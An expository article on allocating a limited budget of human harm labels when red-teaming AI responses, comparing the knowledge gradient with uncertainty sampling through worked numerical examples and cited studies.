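# Choosing which AI outputs humans should label: the knowledge gradient and uncertainty sampling in the search for the most harmful response

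## What does an evaluator with few human labels have to decide?

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system, usually with adversarial prompts, to expose harmful behaviour. A script can send the prompts and store thousands of responses, but judging them is slower. Human red-teamers supply contextual and cultural judgement that automated systems lack, though *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes their work as costly and difficult to scale. Technical responses may also need specialist readers, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists expert annotators among the reasons why evaluating language models is becoming more expensive.

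An evaluator who can't afford to have people label every response must choose which ones they label. Uncertainty sampling picks the response the evaluator is least sure about. The knowledge gradient (KG), a rule from operations research, picks the response whose label should, on average, improve the evaluator's final choice the most.

### Ten thousand responses and two hundred labels

Suppose a red team has 10,000 responses from one model and money for 200 human labels, and must identify the most harmful response so that developers can fix it or report it. If each label goes to a different response, people will read 2% of the collection, so an evaluator who picks the 200 at random has a 2% chance of including the most harmful one.

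Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) used a similar proportion of human labels in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They collected 41,944 responses from seven open-weight models. Two people labelled 1,050 of them, about 2.5%, and an automated judge (a model that scores responses for harm cheaply but makes errors) labelled the whole collection. The judge marked 3.66% of the collection as harmful. At that rate, the red team's 10,000 responses would contain about 366 harmful ones, and a random 200 of them would contain about seven. The human count was also uncertain, since one annotator marked 161 of the 1,050 responses as harmful and the other marked 103.

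A *candidate* is one prompt together with one fixed response to it, and the *pool* is the finite set of candidates from which the evaluator chooses the next one to label. A *label* is one human rating of one candidate. The *budget* is the total number of labels the evaluator can pay for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found ratings that ranged from a yes-or-no flag to a numeric score. A score from 0 to 10 is the easiest to calculate with.

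Raters differ, so one label does not settle how harmful a candidate is. Its *true harm* is the average rating it would get from all qualified raters, and *label noise* is the variation of single ratings around that average. True harm therefore describes how people rate, which may not match the actual danger. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 100-point swings in harm ratings between differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Averaging over more raters would not remove an error that most of them share.

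### What one label does to a belief

The evaluator never observes true harm directly. What the evaluator has is a *belief*, a probability distribution over a candidate's true harm. A normal distribution is the convenient choice, because a mean and a standard deviation describe it completely. Frazier's *Tutorial* (2012) on optimisation by simulation gives the updating rule. Let the belief have mean μ and variance σ², let the label noise have variance λ, and let the new label be y. Then

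new mean = (μ/σ² + y/λ) / (1/σ² + 1/λ)

new variance = 1 / (1/σ² + 1/λ)

The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the label, and whichever has the smaller variance gets the larger weight.

For example, an evaluator's belief about a candidate has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and raters' scores scatter around the true harm with standard deviation 2, so λ is 4. A rater gives the candidate an 8, five points above the mean. The old mean has weight 1 and the label has weight 0.25, so the mean rises by one point, to (3 + 2)/1.25 = 4. The variance falls to 0.8 and the standard deviation to about 0.89. If the evaluator had started less sure, with a standard deviation of 2, the label and the old mean would have had equal weight, and the new mean would have been 5.5.

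The formula for the variance does not include the rating, so a label of 0 would have reduced the standard deviation to 0.89, just as the label of 8 did. An evaluator who trusts this model can therefore calculate in advance how much uncertainty a label will remove, but not which way the mean will move.

The model is an idealisation. It uses a normal distribution, which is unbounded, for a ten-point scale, and it assumes a known noise variance, which Frazier notes nobody knows exactly in practice. A red team has more difficulty forming its starting beliefs. Frazier describes a common procedure that first samples every alternative, often ten times each. For 10,000 candidates this would need 100,000 labels, five hundred times the budget. The starting beliefs therefore have to come from something other than human labels, such as an automated judge, and most candidates will never get a human label.

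### Four goals that call for different labels

The red team wants the single worst response. Another team with the same pool might want to find as many harmful responses as it can, perhaps to build a list of things to repair. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, call this task active search and score it by the number of targets found. When one label remains, it should go to the candidate most likely to be harmful. When more remain, starting with a less likely candidate can be better. In their example, two candidates share the same verdict, harmful with probability ε, and a third is independent of them and harmful with a higher probability δ. If ε is 0.3, δ is 0.4 and the team has two labels, starting with the third candidate finds 0.7 harmful responses on average. Starting with one of the linked pair finds 0.88, because a harmful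 verdict on one shows that the other is harmful too.

A team may instead want to estimate what share of the responses is harmful. Labels on plainly safe responses are then useful too, because those responses count toward the share. Liu and colleagues sort the pool into groups, give more labels to groups that are larger or whose results they expect to vary more, and sample at random within each group to keep the estimate unbiased. With a budget of 70 labels, they cut the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling, but they tested the method on benchmark questions with checkable answers, not on harm ratings.

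An evaluator can estimate the rate of unsafe responses accurately and still miss many of the prompts that produce them. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts, first with five responses to each prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150. The share of unsafe responses rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

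The remaining goal is to train a classifier that will sort future responses by itself. Uncertainty sampling is well suited to this goal. Garnett and colleagues describe a form of it that selects for labeling the item whose probability of belonging to the class is closest to one half. They also point out that labels that serve a search very well can still leave the model inaccurate over large parts of the domain.

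An example with three candidates that humans have not yet labeled shows how much the goals differ. In this example, a response counts as harmful when its true harm is above 5.

| Candidate | Belief mean | Standard deviation | Chance of being harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 0.3 | almost 100% |
| B | 7.5 | 1.5 | 95% |
| C | 5.0 | 1.0 | 50% |

A team that wants one more harmful response for its list should label A, while a team that trains a classifier by the closest-to-one-half rule would label C. An evaluator who must name the single worst response would learn little from labelling either, because A is already the favourite and its mean will barely move, and C has practically no chance of overtaking it. B has about a one in four chance of being worse than A, so this evaluator should label B. Uncertainty sampling would also choose B if it measured uncertainty by standard deviation,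 but it would choose C if it measured closeness to the harmful/safe boundary.

### Fixed responses and repeated prompts

When several people rate one fixed response, their ratings vary only because the raters differ. A red team could also rank prompts, drawing a new response from the model each time it samples a prompt. Those ratings vary both because the raters differ and because the responses do.

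The second source of variation can be large. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 313 harmful requests, sampled 10,000 answers to each from five models, and scored the answers with an automated judge. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at every step. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three samples per prompt.

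If a prompt fails with probability p on each independent try, then N tries produce no failure with probability (1 − p)^N. At p = 1%, five tries produce no failure 95% of the time, and even 150 tries produce none 22% of the time.

"Worst" is also ambiguous when ranking prompts. Suppose prompt P produces ten responses, each with a true harm of 6, and prompt Q produces nine with a true harm of 1 and one with a true harm of 10. P has the higher average harm, 6 against 1.9, but Q has the most harmful single response. A developer should look at P first if they care about what users ordinarily receive, or Q if they are more concerned about a single response that does serious damage.

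Standard selection methods would return P. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) defines the best alternative as the one with the largest mean, and treats selection by a quantile or a proportion as a related but separate problem. An evaluator who wants the worst single response can store the sampled responses and treat each one as a separate candidate. Q's one terrible answer then has a true harm of 10, because it is no longer averaged with Q's nine harmless answers. This makes the pool larger, and the pool still lacks any answers that nobody sampled.

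### How good was the final choice?

Hong and colleagues trace the problem of picking the best of several alternatives from noisy samples, which statisticians call *ranking and selection*, to agricultural and clinical work in the 1950s. Experimenters who had shown that several grains or drugs differed wanted to know which was the best. Only the final selection counts in this tradition, unlike in the multi-armed bandit problem in machine learning, where every poor choice along the way adds to the loss. For the red team, reading a harmless response wastes one label and does no other damage.

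Frazier separates deciding what to sample from deciding what to select at the end. The final selection is easy once the evaluator has formed beliefs about the candidates. An evaluator who wants the response with the highest expected true harm picks the candidate with the highest belief mean. Allocating the labels is hard, and the size of the red team's pool makes it harder. According to Hong and colleagues, classic procedures were typically used for problems with fewer than 500 alternatives.

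Two measures of success matter most. *Opportunity cost* is the true harm of the worst candidate in the pool minus the true harm of the candidate that the evaluator selects. The *probability of correct selection* is the chance that the selected candidate is truly the worst. Unlike opportunity cost, it treats all mistakes alike, whatever their size.

Probability of correct selection and average opportunity cost can rank the same two rules in opposite orders. Suppose the worst candidate has a true harm of 9.2, the runner-up 9.1, and a middling candidate 4.0. Rule X selects the worst candidate 60% of the time and the middling one otherwise. Rule Y selects the worst candidate 30% of the time and the runner-up otherwise. X has twice the probability of correct selection, but Y has the lower average opportunity cost, at 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 compared with 0.4 × 5.2 = 2.08 for X.

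For a team that wants to find and fix dangerous behaviour, Y is clearly the better rule, and opportunity cost is the right measure. The probability of correct selection is the right measure when a near miss has no value, for instance when the team must certify that no response in the pool was worse than the one it named. This standard is hard to meet in a large pool. Hong and colleagues explain that a procedure may be unable to guarantee a given probability of correct selection when the top means are very close, and near ties at the top are likely among several hundred harmful responses scored on a ten-point scale. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026) describes a less strict measure, the probability of good selection, which also accepts any alternative close enough to the best.

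All these measures require the candidates' true harms. A researcher can calculate the measures in a simulation, or for a pool in which every candidate has many ratings. A red team in the field can only estimate its opportunity cost from its beliefs about those harms.

The budget of 200 is itself a choice. Chick and colleagues distinguish three classes of procedure. The first spends a fixed budget as well as possible, the second reaches a fixed precision with as few samples as possible, and the third weighs the cost of further samples against the expected loss from a poor selection. The red team has a fixed budget, so its problem belongs to the first class. If the team could estimate the loss from overlooking a more harmful response, it might well find that 200 was too many or too few.

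The evaluator still needs a way to compare labels before paying for them. The *value of information* is how much an observation is expected to improve the decision that follows it. Frazier credits Ronald Howard, writing in 1966, with pioneering its calculation. Suppose the evaluator knows that candidate D has a true harm of 6, while candidate E has a true harm of 9 with probability 20% and 3 with probability 80%. Without further information, the evaluator selects D and gets 6. With a noiseless label on E, the evaluator would switch to E if its harm were 9 and otherwise stay with D, for an average of 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.6. The label is therefore worth 6.6 − 6 = 0.6 points of harm.

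Another candidate, F, has a true harm of either 0 or 5.5, with equal probability. The evaluator is less sure about F than about E, with a standard deviation of 2.75 against 2.4, so uncertainty sampling by standard deviation would choose F for labelling. But F would be less harmful than D even at 5.5. The value of labelling F is therefore zero, because the evaluator would select D whatever the result.

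## How does the knowledge gradient choose the next label?

The calculation for candidates E and F compared the expected harm of the response the evaluator would select with a label and without one. Under the knowledge gradient, the evaluator makes this comparison for every candidate in the pool and labels the one with the largest difference. Each belief is now a normal distribution instead of a pair of possible values, so the average becomes an integral, though one with a short solution.

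*Bayesian look ahead one-stage sampling allocations for selection of the best population* (Gupta and Miescke, 1996) introduced the rule for independent normal populations with a common known variance. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik later analysed it in *A Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Sequential Information Collection* (2008). According to *The Conjunction of the Knowledge Gradient and the Economic Approach to Simulation Selection* (Chick and Frazier, 2009), they named it the knowledge gradient because it compares expected value under two different amounts of knowledge. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) describes it as a "strong, well-studied policy" for this kind of problem.

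### From the final selection back to the next label

If the evaluator had to stop now, they would select the candidate with the highest belief mean, which is also the true harm they expect that candidate to have. The value of a label is therefore how much they expect it to raise the highest belief mean in the pool.

The evaluator's belief about one candidate has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the highest mean among the other candidates is m. If beliefs are independent, a label on this candidate changes μ but not m. The evaluator will then select the candidate with the higher mean.

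To see how far μ may move, it helps to rearrange the updating rule:

new mean = μ + (σ² / (σ² + λ)) × (y − μ)

Here y is the rating and λ is the variance of the label noise. Until the rater answers, y is uncertain for two reasons. The evaluator doesn't know the candidate's true harm, which contributes σ² to the variance, and the rater may score above or below the true harm, which contributes λ. The difference y − μ therefore has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √(σ² + λ). Multiplying this by the fraction in front gives the standard deviation of the coming change in the mean:

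s = σ² / √(σ² + λ)

Of the two standard deviations, σ measures how unsure the evaluator is about the candidate, and s measures how far a single label is likely to move the evaluator's estimate. If raters were perfect, λ would be zero and s would equal σ, but when raters are very noisy, s is close to zero even when σ is large. Equivalently, s² is the belief variance before the label minus the belief variance after it (Powell and Ryzhov, 2018, *Optimal Learning*).

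The next quantity is the distance between the candidate and its strongest rival, in units of s:

z = −|μ − m| / s

Powell and Ryzhov call z the normalised influence of the candidate. It is zero when the candidate is level with the best of the others, and it becomes more negative as the gap grows or as labels become less able to close it. The value of the label is then

KG value = s × (zΦ(z) + φ(z))

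where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The formula is easiest to derive for a candidate that is behind the leader. Its new mean will be μ + sU, where U is a standard normal variable. The label improves the selection only if the new mean exceeds m, which happens when U is greater than −z. The improvement is then s(U + z). Averaging over all values of U above −z gives sφ(z) from the U term and szΦ(z) from the constant term. Labeling the current leader improves the selection only if its mean drops below m. The evaluator then switches to the runner-up and gains the difference. The same formula applies because the normal curve is symmetric.

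No label raises a candidate's mean on average, because a high rating is as likely as an equally surprising low one. A label is still useful because the evaluator can respond to it, selecting a trailing candidate if its rating is high and keeping the old leader if it is low, which loses only the label. The value of a label is therefore never negative.

A label that cannot change the selection has no value, as with candidate F. The same is true of labeling a leader so far ahead that no rating could bring it below the runner-up. The label may raise or lower the leader's mean, but the expected change is zero.

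Under the normal model, a sufficiently extreme rating is always possible, so the value is exactly zero only when the evaluator has no uncertainty left about the candidate. But the term in brackets shrinks quickly as z falls, from 0.399 when z is 0 to 0.083 at −1, 0.0085 at −2 and 0.0004 at −3.

This assumes that the evaluator will select the candidate with the highest mean. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* also considers a cautious decision-maker, who accepts a candidate only if its mean exceeds a threshold that rises with the remaining uncertainty. A single measurement rarely gets a candidate past this threshold, so the one-step values are nearly the same for all candidates and give little guidance. A red team could face this problem if its developers refuse to act on a response until the evidence of harm is very strong.

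### Four candidates on a ten-point scale

In this example, four new candidates have harm scores from 0 to 10, and the label noise variance is 1. The evaluator's belief mean is highest for candidate A, at 7.

| Candidate | Belief mean | Standard deviation | s | z | Chance that a label changes the selection | KG value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.22 | −2.24 | 1% | 0.001 |
| B | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 24% | 0.100 |
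| C | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.79 | −1.68 | 5% | 0.035 |
| D | 6.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | −0.80 | 21% | 0.150 |

For D, the belief variance is 1.5² = 2.25, so s = 2.25/√3.25 = 1.248. The best of the others is A, which is one point higher, so z = −1/1.248 = −0.801. This gives Φ(z) = 0.2115 and φ(z) = 0.2894. The term in brackets is −0.801 × 0.2115 + 0.2894 = 0.120, and the KG value is 1.248 × 0.120 = 0.150. This is the largest of the four KG values, so the evaluator labels D.

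B is closer to the lead than D and slightly more likely to take it (24% against 21%), but the knowledge gradient chooses D because its likely gain is larger. If a label puts B in front, B's new mean will exceed A's by about 0.42 points on average. For D the average lead would be 0.71 points, and 0.71 × 21% is more than 0.42 × 24%. A rule based only on the chance of changing the selection would have chosen B. Uncertainty sampling by standard deviation would have started with C, which has the widest belief, but C is three points behind and a single rating will rarely put it in front.

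Suppose a rater now gives D a 9. The fraction σ²/(σ² + λ) is 2.25/3.25 = 0.69, so D's mean rises by 0.69 × 3 to 8.08, and its standard deviation falls to 0.83. D overtakes A, as it would have with any rating above 7.44. A rating of 4 would have lowered D's mean to 4.62 and left A in the lead. The evaluator recalculates all four values after either rating.

| Candidate | KG value before the rating | After D gets a 9 | After D gets a 4 |
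|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.100 |
| C | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| D | 0.150 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

If D is labeled 4, the next label goes to B. If D is labeled 9, the next label goes to C, even though C has the lowest mean. In that case every other response is at least a point behind D, and C is the only one whose mean can still move by several points. The best available label is then worth 0.007 points of harm, about a twentieth of what the label on D was worth.

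The knowledge gradient sometimes chooses the leader, although the leader was never worth labelling in this example. Powell and Ryzhov give an example with five choices, with means of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 and again a noise variance of 1. The leader, at 28, has a standard deviation of 4, and the most uncertain choice, at 24, has a standard deviation of 5. The KG value is 0.75 for the leader and 0.57 for the choice at 24, so the rule measures the leader. An evaluator who is quite unsure about the leader has good reason to check it, since it may be worse than the runner-up.

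### What the proofs cover

Frazier, Powell and Dayanik proved that KG is optimal at two extremes. When one label remains, KG is optimal by construction, because the evaluator's goal is to maximise the expected true harm of the candidate they are about to select, and KG maximises exactly that. As the number of labels grows without limit, KG is certain to find the worst candidate.

The second result holds because the evaluator always returns to a neglected candidate. As long as nobody labels that candidate, its standard deviation and its s stay the same. The gap between it and the leader may change, but belief means converge as labels accumulate, so the gap stays bounded and the candidate's KG value can't shrink to zero. Meanwhile, each label given to another candidate narrows the belief about that candidate and makes further labels for it less valuable. The KG values of the candidates that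 keep receiving labels eventually fall below that of the neglected candidate, and the evaluator chooses it. Every candidate therefore keeps receiving labels, and as labeling continues without end, every belief mean converges to the true harm.

This guarantee is modest, because an evaluator who labels candidates at random will also find the worst one eventually. Powell and Ryzhov list several other simple rules with the same property, but some popular rules lack it. In *The Knowledge Gradient*, Powell recounts that he and Frazier proved that interval estimation, which samples the candidate whose mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation is highest, is one of these. According to Powell and Ryzhov, KG is the only rule of its type that is optimal both with one measurement left and as the number of measurements goes to infinity. With only two candidates, it is optimal for any budget.

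Two hundred labels for 10,000 candidates is far from both extremes. The 2008 paper bounds how much KG can lose in such cases, but KG does lose something because it chooses each of the first 199 labels as if it were the last. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, object that this is the wrong approach for every label except the final one, because an earlier label can be useful for showing where to label next, even if it can't change the selection by itself. Their method therefore uses a forward-looking rule for most of the budget and switches to KG near the end.

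Noisy raters make the problem worse. Suppose the leader has a known true harm of 7, another candidate has a belief mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. One label on the second candidate is worth about 0.00005 points, while four are worth about 0.0043 together, more than ninety times as much. This is because one rating could hardly ever raise the candidate's mean above 7, but four sometimes could. Powell and Ryzhov call this pattern an S-curve, in which the first few noisy measurements add almost nothing and the next few add a great deal. An evaluator who uses plain KG considers only the value of one more label for each candidate, and so may pass over a candidate that is worth labeling four times.

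### When the next label costs more than it is worth

The evaluator can also use the KG value to decide when to stop labeling. If even the best available label is worth less than it costs, the evaluator stops and selects the candidate with the highest mean.

To apply this rule, the team must convert the cost of a label into points of harm. Suppose a label costs $4, and the team would pay $100 to find a response that is one point more harmful. The label's cost is then equivalent to 0.04 points. In the example with four candidates, labelling D was worthwhile because the label was worth 0.150 points, which is more than 0.04. If D gets a 9, the best remaining label is worth only 0.007 points, so the team should stop and report D. If D gets a 4, a label on B is still worth 0.100 points, so the team should continue.

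*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives a rule of the same form for Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input to an expensive process. The search stops when no input's expected improvement is worth the cost of evaluating it.

The one-step rule tends to stop too early. Chick and Frazier simulated an analyst who could sample one uncertain system, at a cost of 1 per sample, before choosing between it and an alternative of known value. In one experiment, the starting belief carried as much information as a single sample. The one-step rule stopped after about 7 samples on average, compared with 64 for a nearly optimal rule, and its net reward was 2.5% lower. In another, the starting belief carried as much information as 100 samples, so one more sample could barely change it. The one-step rule stopped after about 11 samples instead of 322, and its net reward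 was 57% lower.

The S-curve again explains this, since a single sample was not worth its cost but a long series would have been. Chick and Frazier's remedy is to continue sampling if some number of samples from one system would repay their total cost. This version came within 0.15% of the nearly optimal reward in the first experiment and within 5.5% in the second. They also simulated a choice among twenty systems, using each version both to allocate samples and to decide when to stop. The average opportunity cost was 8,719 with the one-step version and 1,642 with the multi-step version.

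A red team can tell which experiment resembles its own situation by dividing the noise variance by the belief variance. The result is how many labels the starting belief is worth. For D it was 1/2.25, less than half a label, so one rating moved the mean a long way. A team with an accurate automated judge and raters who disagree widely would have a much higher number, and should be wary of stopping as soon as one label looks too expensive. If the team has already paid for 200 nonrefundable labels, the next label costs nothing and the team should use all of them.

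### When some labels cost more than others

Labels may differ in cost. A long response about chemistry may need a specialist, while anyone can rate a short insult. The usual way to account for this is to divide each KG value by the cost of the label and choose the largest ratio. Goldberger and Rudi define KG this way for human evaluators, who can either rate one item or compare two, at different costs. Because the ratio puts both tasks on one scale, it can be used to choose the task as well as the items.

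Suppose rating D requires a specialist and costs four times as much as rating any of the others. D's value per unit of cost is then 0.150/4 = 0.037, so B, at 0.100, should get the next label. D would be the better choice only if its label cost less than one and a half times as much as B's.

Dividing by cost is a rule of thumb that makes sense while the money saved on one label can still pay for others, but it gives up the guarantee for the last label. If the team can buy only one more label, can afford either and has no other use for the money, it should label D, because 0.150 is more than 0.100.

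The best policy is known exactly for a special case with unequal costs, the Pandora's Box problem. Each box has its own price, and opening it reveals its content completely. The decision-maker gives each box a Gittins index, which is the sure reward at which they would be indifferent between opening the box and leaving it shut. They open boxes in descending order of this index and stop when the best content found is at least as good as the index of every closed box. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) bases a rule for more complicated searches on this policy.

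Candidate E from the earlier example has a true harm of 9 with probability 20% and 3 with probability 80%. If a noiseless label on E costs 0.2 points, its fair value is 8, because 0.2 × (9 − 8) = 0.2. The evaluator should label E only if the most harmful candidate known so far has a harm below 8. Human ratings don't fit this model well, since one rating leaves the true harm uncertain and the evaluator may want a second.

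### Computing the values for a large pool

KG takes little computation when beliefs are independent. The evaluator finds the two highest means in the pool, then applies the formula once to each candidate, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the pool. For 10,000 candidates and 200 labels, this takes two million short calculations. The evaluator can skip some of them, because a new rating changes the belief about only one candidate. If the two highest means stay the same, only that candidate needs a new KG value.

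Computing an optimal plan for the whole budget is infeasible. There are 10^800 ways to assign 200 labels in sequence to 10,000 candidates, even before accounting for how each choice should depend on the ratings so far. Goldberger and Rudi call the full problem intractable for this reason. KG avoids it by looking only one label ahead. This calculation takes more work when a label on one response also changes the beliefs about similar ones.

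Powell recommends KG for problems where experiments are expensive and decisions must rely heavily on prior knowledge. He also considers it an advantage that KG has no parameters to tune. However, KG needs a starting belief about every candidate, and the evaluator's choice of those beliefs strongly affects which candidates get labeled.

Suppose first that the evaluator cannot tell the 10,000 responses apart and gives each a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, with a noise variance of 1. All the KG values are equal, so the first label goes to a response at random. If it gets an 8, its mean rises to 7. A second label on it is now worth practically nothing, because it is four points ahead of the rest and its standard deviation has fallen to 0.89. A label on any untouched response is worth about 0.008, so the evaluator moves on to new responses and returns to an old one only when another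 response's mean comes close to its mean. When every response starts with the same mean and standard deviation, KG doesn't help the evaluator choose among the untouched ones, and the search is not much better than a random one.

Starting beliefs from an automated judge would separate the responses, but they can mislead the evaluator if their standard deviations are too small. In the example with four candidates, C had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If the evaluator had trusted the judge more and set C's standard deviation to 0.5, z would have been −13.4 and the KG value practically zero. C might still be the most harmful response in the pool, for instance if it describes something dangerous in harmless-looking language that the judge did not recognise, but the evaluator would never use one of the 200 labels on it. The proof that KG eventually returns to every candidate still holds,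 but the return could take more labels than any team would buy.

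## When do the two rules agree, and which wins in simulation?

An evaluator using uncertainty sampling would label candidate C first, whereas one using the knowledge gradient would start with D. Uncertainty sampling selects the candidate the evaluator knows least about, without comparing any candidate with the leader.

There are two common ways to measure the evaluator's uncertainty. The evaluator can label the candidate whose harm score has the largest variance under their current beliefs, or the candidate whose probability of being harmful is closest to one half. The second measure requires a boundary between harmful and safe, and it picks the candidate whose verdict has the largest variance. If a response is harmful with probability p, a verdict of 1 for harmful and 0 for safe has variance p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. But the variance of the verdict can be small when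 the variance of the score is large. If the boundary is 5 and a response's true harm could be anywhere from 6 to 10, the evaluator is quite unsure of the score but certain that the response is harmful.

### A method for training classifiers

The name "uncertainty sampling" comes from Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They wanted to train a program to recognise news stories on a given subject without having people read hundreds of thousands of them. Random selection works badly for rare subjects. If one story in 1,000 is on the subject and people can label 500, a random sample will usually contain no examples of the subject for the program to learn from.

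In uncertainty sampling, a classifier trained on a few labelled examples estimates the probability that each unlabelled text belongs to a given class. People label the texts whose probabilities are closest to one half, the classifier trains again on everything labelled so far, and the cycle repeats.

Lewis and Gale compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling and with *relevance sampling*, which labels the texts most likely to belong to the target class. They used 371,454 Associated Press headlines and ten subjects, none of which covered more than 0.5% of the headlines. Each run started with three headlines on the subject and added 996 more, four at a time. The labels came from keywords already attached to the stories, not from human raters.

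Uncertainty sampling produced the best classifiers. For stories about Burma, its classifier scored 0.653 and relevance sampling's scored 0.201, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to finding the right stories and avoiding wrong ones. In most cases, random sampling needed at least 100,000 labels to match uncertainty sampling with fewer than 1,000. For six of the ten subjects, the 999 headlines produced a better classifier than the full training set of 319,463, though Lewis and Gale suspected that their method of choosing words as features handled large training sets badly.

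Relevance sampling produced worse classifiers than uncertainty sampling, but Lewis and Gale considered it reasonable for someone who cares more about finding relevant texts than about training a good classifier. A red team looking for the most harmful response is closer to that situation.

The theory that motivated Lewis and Gale's method also assumed better labels than a red team can get. In that theory, called query by committee, people label the examples on which two classifiers disagree, with both classifiers drawn at random from those that fit all the labels so far. The proofs that this produces accurate classifiers from very few labels assume that the labels have no noise and that some classifier can be perfectly right. Lewis and Gale used one classifier instead of two, and acknowledged that a single classifier tends to underestimate its own uncertainty. An evaluator who takes the probabilities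 from one automated judge has the same problem.

### The same four candidates with two different goals

With the harmful/safe boundary at 5, both forms of uncertainty sampling choose C, because it has the largest standard deviation and its 31% chance of being harmful is the closest to one half.

| Candidate | Belief mean | Standard deviation | Chance of being harmful | Value of a label for sorting | KG value |
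|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 0.5 | almost 100% | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| B | 6.5 | 1.0 | 93% | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| C | 4.0 | 2.0 | 31% | 0.322 | 0.035 |
| D | 6.0 | 1.5 | 75% | 0.150 | 0.150 |

The sorting column gives the value of a label to an evaluator who must instead sort every response into a harmful pile or a safe pile. The penalty for a mistake is the distance between the response's true harm and the boundary at 5. The KG formula still applies, but the gap is now between the candidate's mean and the boundary instead of its strongest rival, so z = −|μ − 5|/s. D has the same value in both columns because its mean happens to be one point from both the boundary and A's mean.

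A label on C is worth more than twice as much as a label on D if the evaluator has to sort the responses. If they have to name the most harmful one, it is worth less than a quarter as much, so C is a poor choice.

Suppose a rater gives C a 6. Its mean rises from 4 to 5.6, and an evaluator sorting responses reclassifies it from safe to harmful. An evaluator who must name the worst response still selects A, as they would after any rating of C below 7.75. For someone training a classifier, the label on C also helps the classifier judge similar responses.

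Uncertainty sampling's choice of C depends on where the boundary is. With the boundary at 5.5, C's chance of being harmful falls to 23% and D's to 63%, so uncertainty sampling picks D, as KG did, but only by coincidence. Raising the boundary to the leader's mean would not make the two rules agree reliably, because A, the leader, would then have exactly a 50% chance of exceeding it and would get the label, which is worth 0.001. The same would happen with any leader, since a normal belief always puts half its probability above its mean.

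The variance form has another weakness in a search for the maximum. Since the ratings do not affect the variances, the evaluator can write down the whole sequence of labels before anyone reads a response. For these four candidates it begins C, D, B, C, D, B, C, D, B. The sequence is the same whether D's first rating is a 9 or a 1, so even after a 1, two of the next seven labels go to D. Under KG, the evaluator would give those two labels to other candidates.

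### Cases in which the rules choose the same candidate

With only two candidates, KG always labels the more uncertain one if the label noise is the same for both. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik proved this in their 2008 paper, along with the stronger result that no other rule does better for any budget.

Each candidate's strongest rival is the other, so both have the same gap. Their KG values can differ only through s, which is larger for the candidate with the larger standard deviation. KG therefore chooses that candidate.

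After the last label, the higher of the two belief means equals their average plus half the distance between them. Labels do not change the average in expectation, so the evaluator should maximize the expected distance. The expected distance grows with the variance of the movement in the means, which equals the variance that the labels remove from the two beliefs. The best plan therefore removes the most variance in total.

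Suppose the belief variances are 4 and 1, the noise variance is 1, and the team can collect two labels. A first label on the more uncertain candidate reduces its variance from 4 to 0.8, removing 3.2. The other candidate is now the more uncertain one, and a label on it removes 0.5, for a total of 3.7. Two labels on the first candidate would remove 3.56, and two on the other would remove 0.67. Each further label on the same candidate removes less than the previous one, so a team that always takes the largest available reduction also gets the largest total. Choosing the second label based on the first rating cannot increase this total, because the ratings do not affect how much variance a label removes.

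The two rules can disagree even with two candidates if one candidate's labels are noisier than the other's. Suppose the first candidate has a belief variance of 4 and a noise variance of 16, perhaps because raters disagree about a joke, and the second has a belief variance of 2.25 and a noise variance of 1. One label would reduce the first belief variance by 0.8 and the second by 1.56. KG therefore labels the second candidate, while uncertainty sampling labels the first because its belief variance is larger.

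Frazier, Powell and Dayanik found a second case, in which the pool can have any size. Labels must be free of noise, so that one label reveals the true harm, and candidates with higher means must also have higher variances. The leader is then the most uncertain candidate, so uncertainty sampling labels it. The knowledge gradient labels it too, because it has the largest s and its gap to the runner-up is as small as any gap in the pool. Once its true harm is known, the same reasoning applies to the remaining candidate with the highest mean, so both rules label the candidates in descending order of mean.

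This order is optimal too. If the evaluator plans to read one candidate and leave unread another with a higher mean and a higher variance, swapping the two cannot make the expected result worse. The second candidate is more likely to turn out very harmful, and if it is less harmful than expected, the evaluator can select something else. Working backwards from the last label, the evaluator can repeat the swap until the plan is to read from the top of the list.

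The rules also agree on the next label when all the belief means are equal and the noise is the same. Every gap is then zero, and the KG value is 0.399 times s. The agreement usually ends once a rating separates the means.

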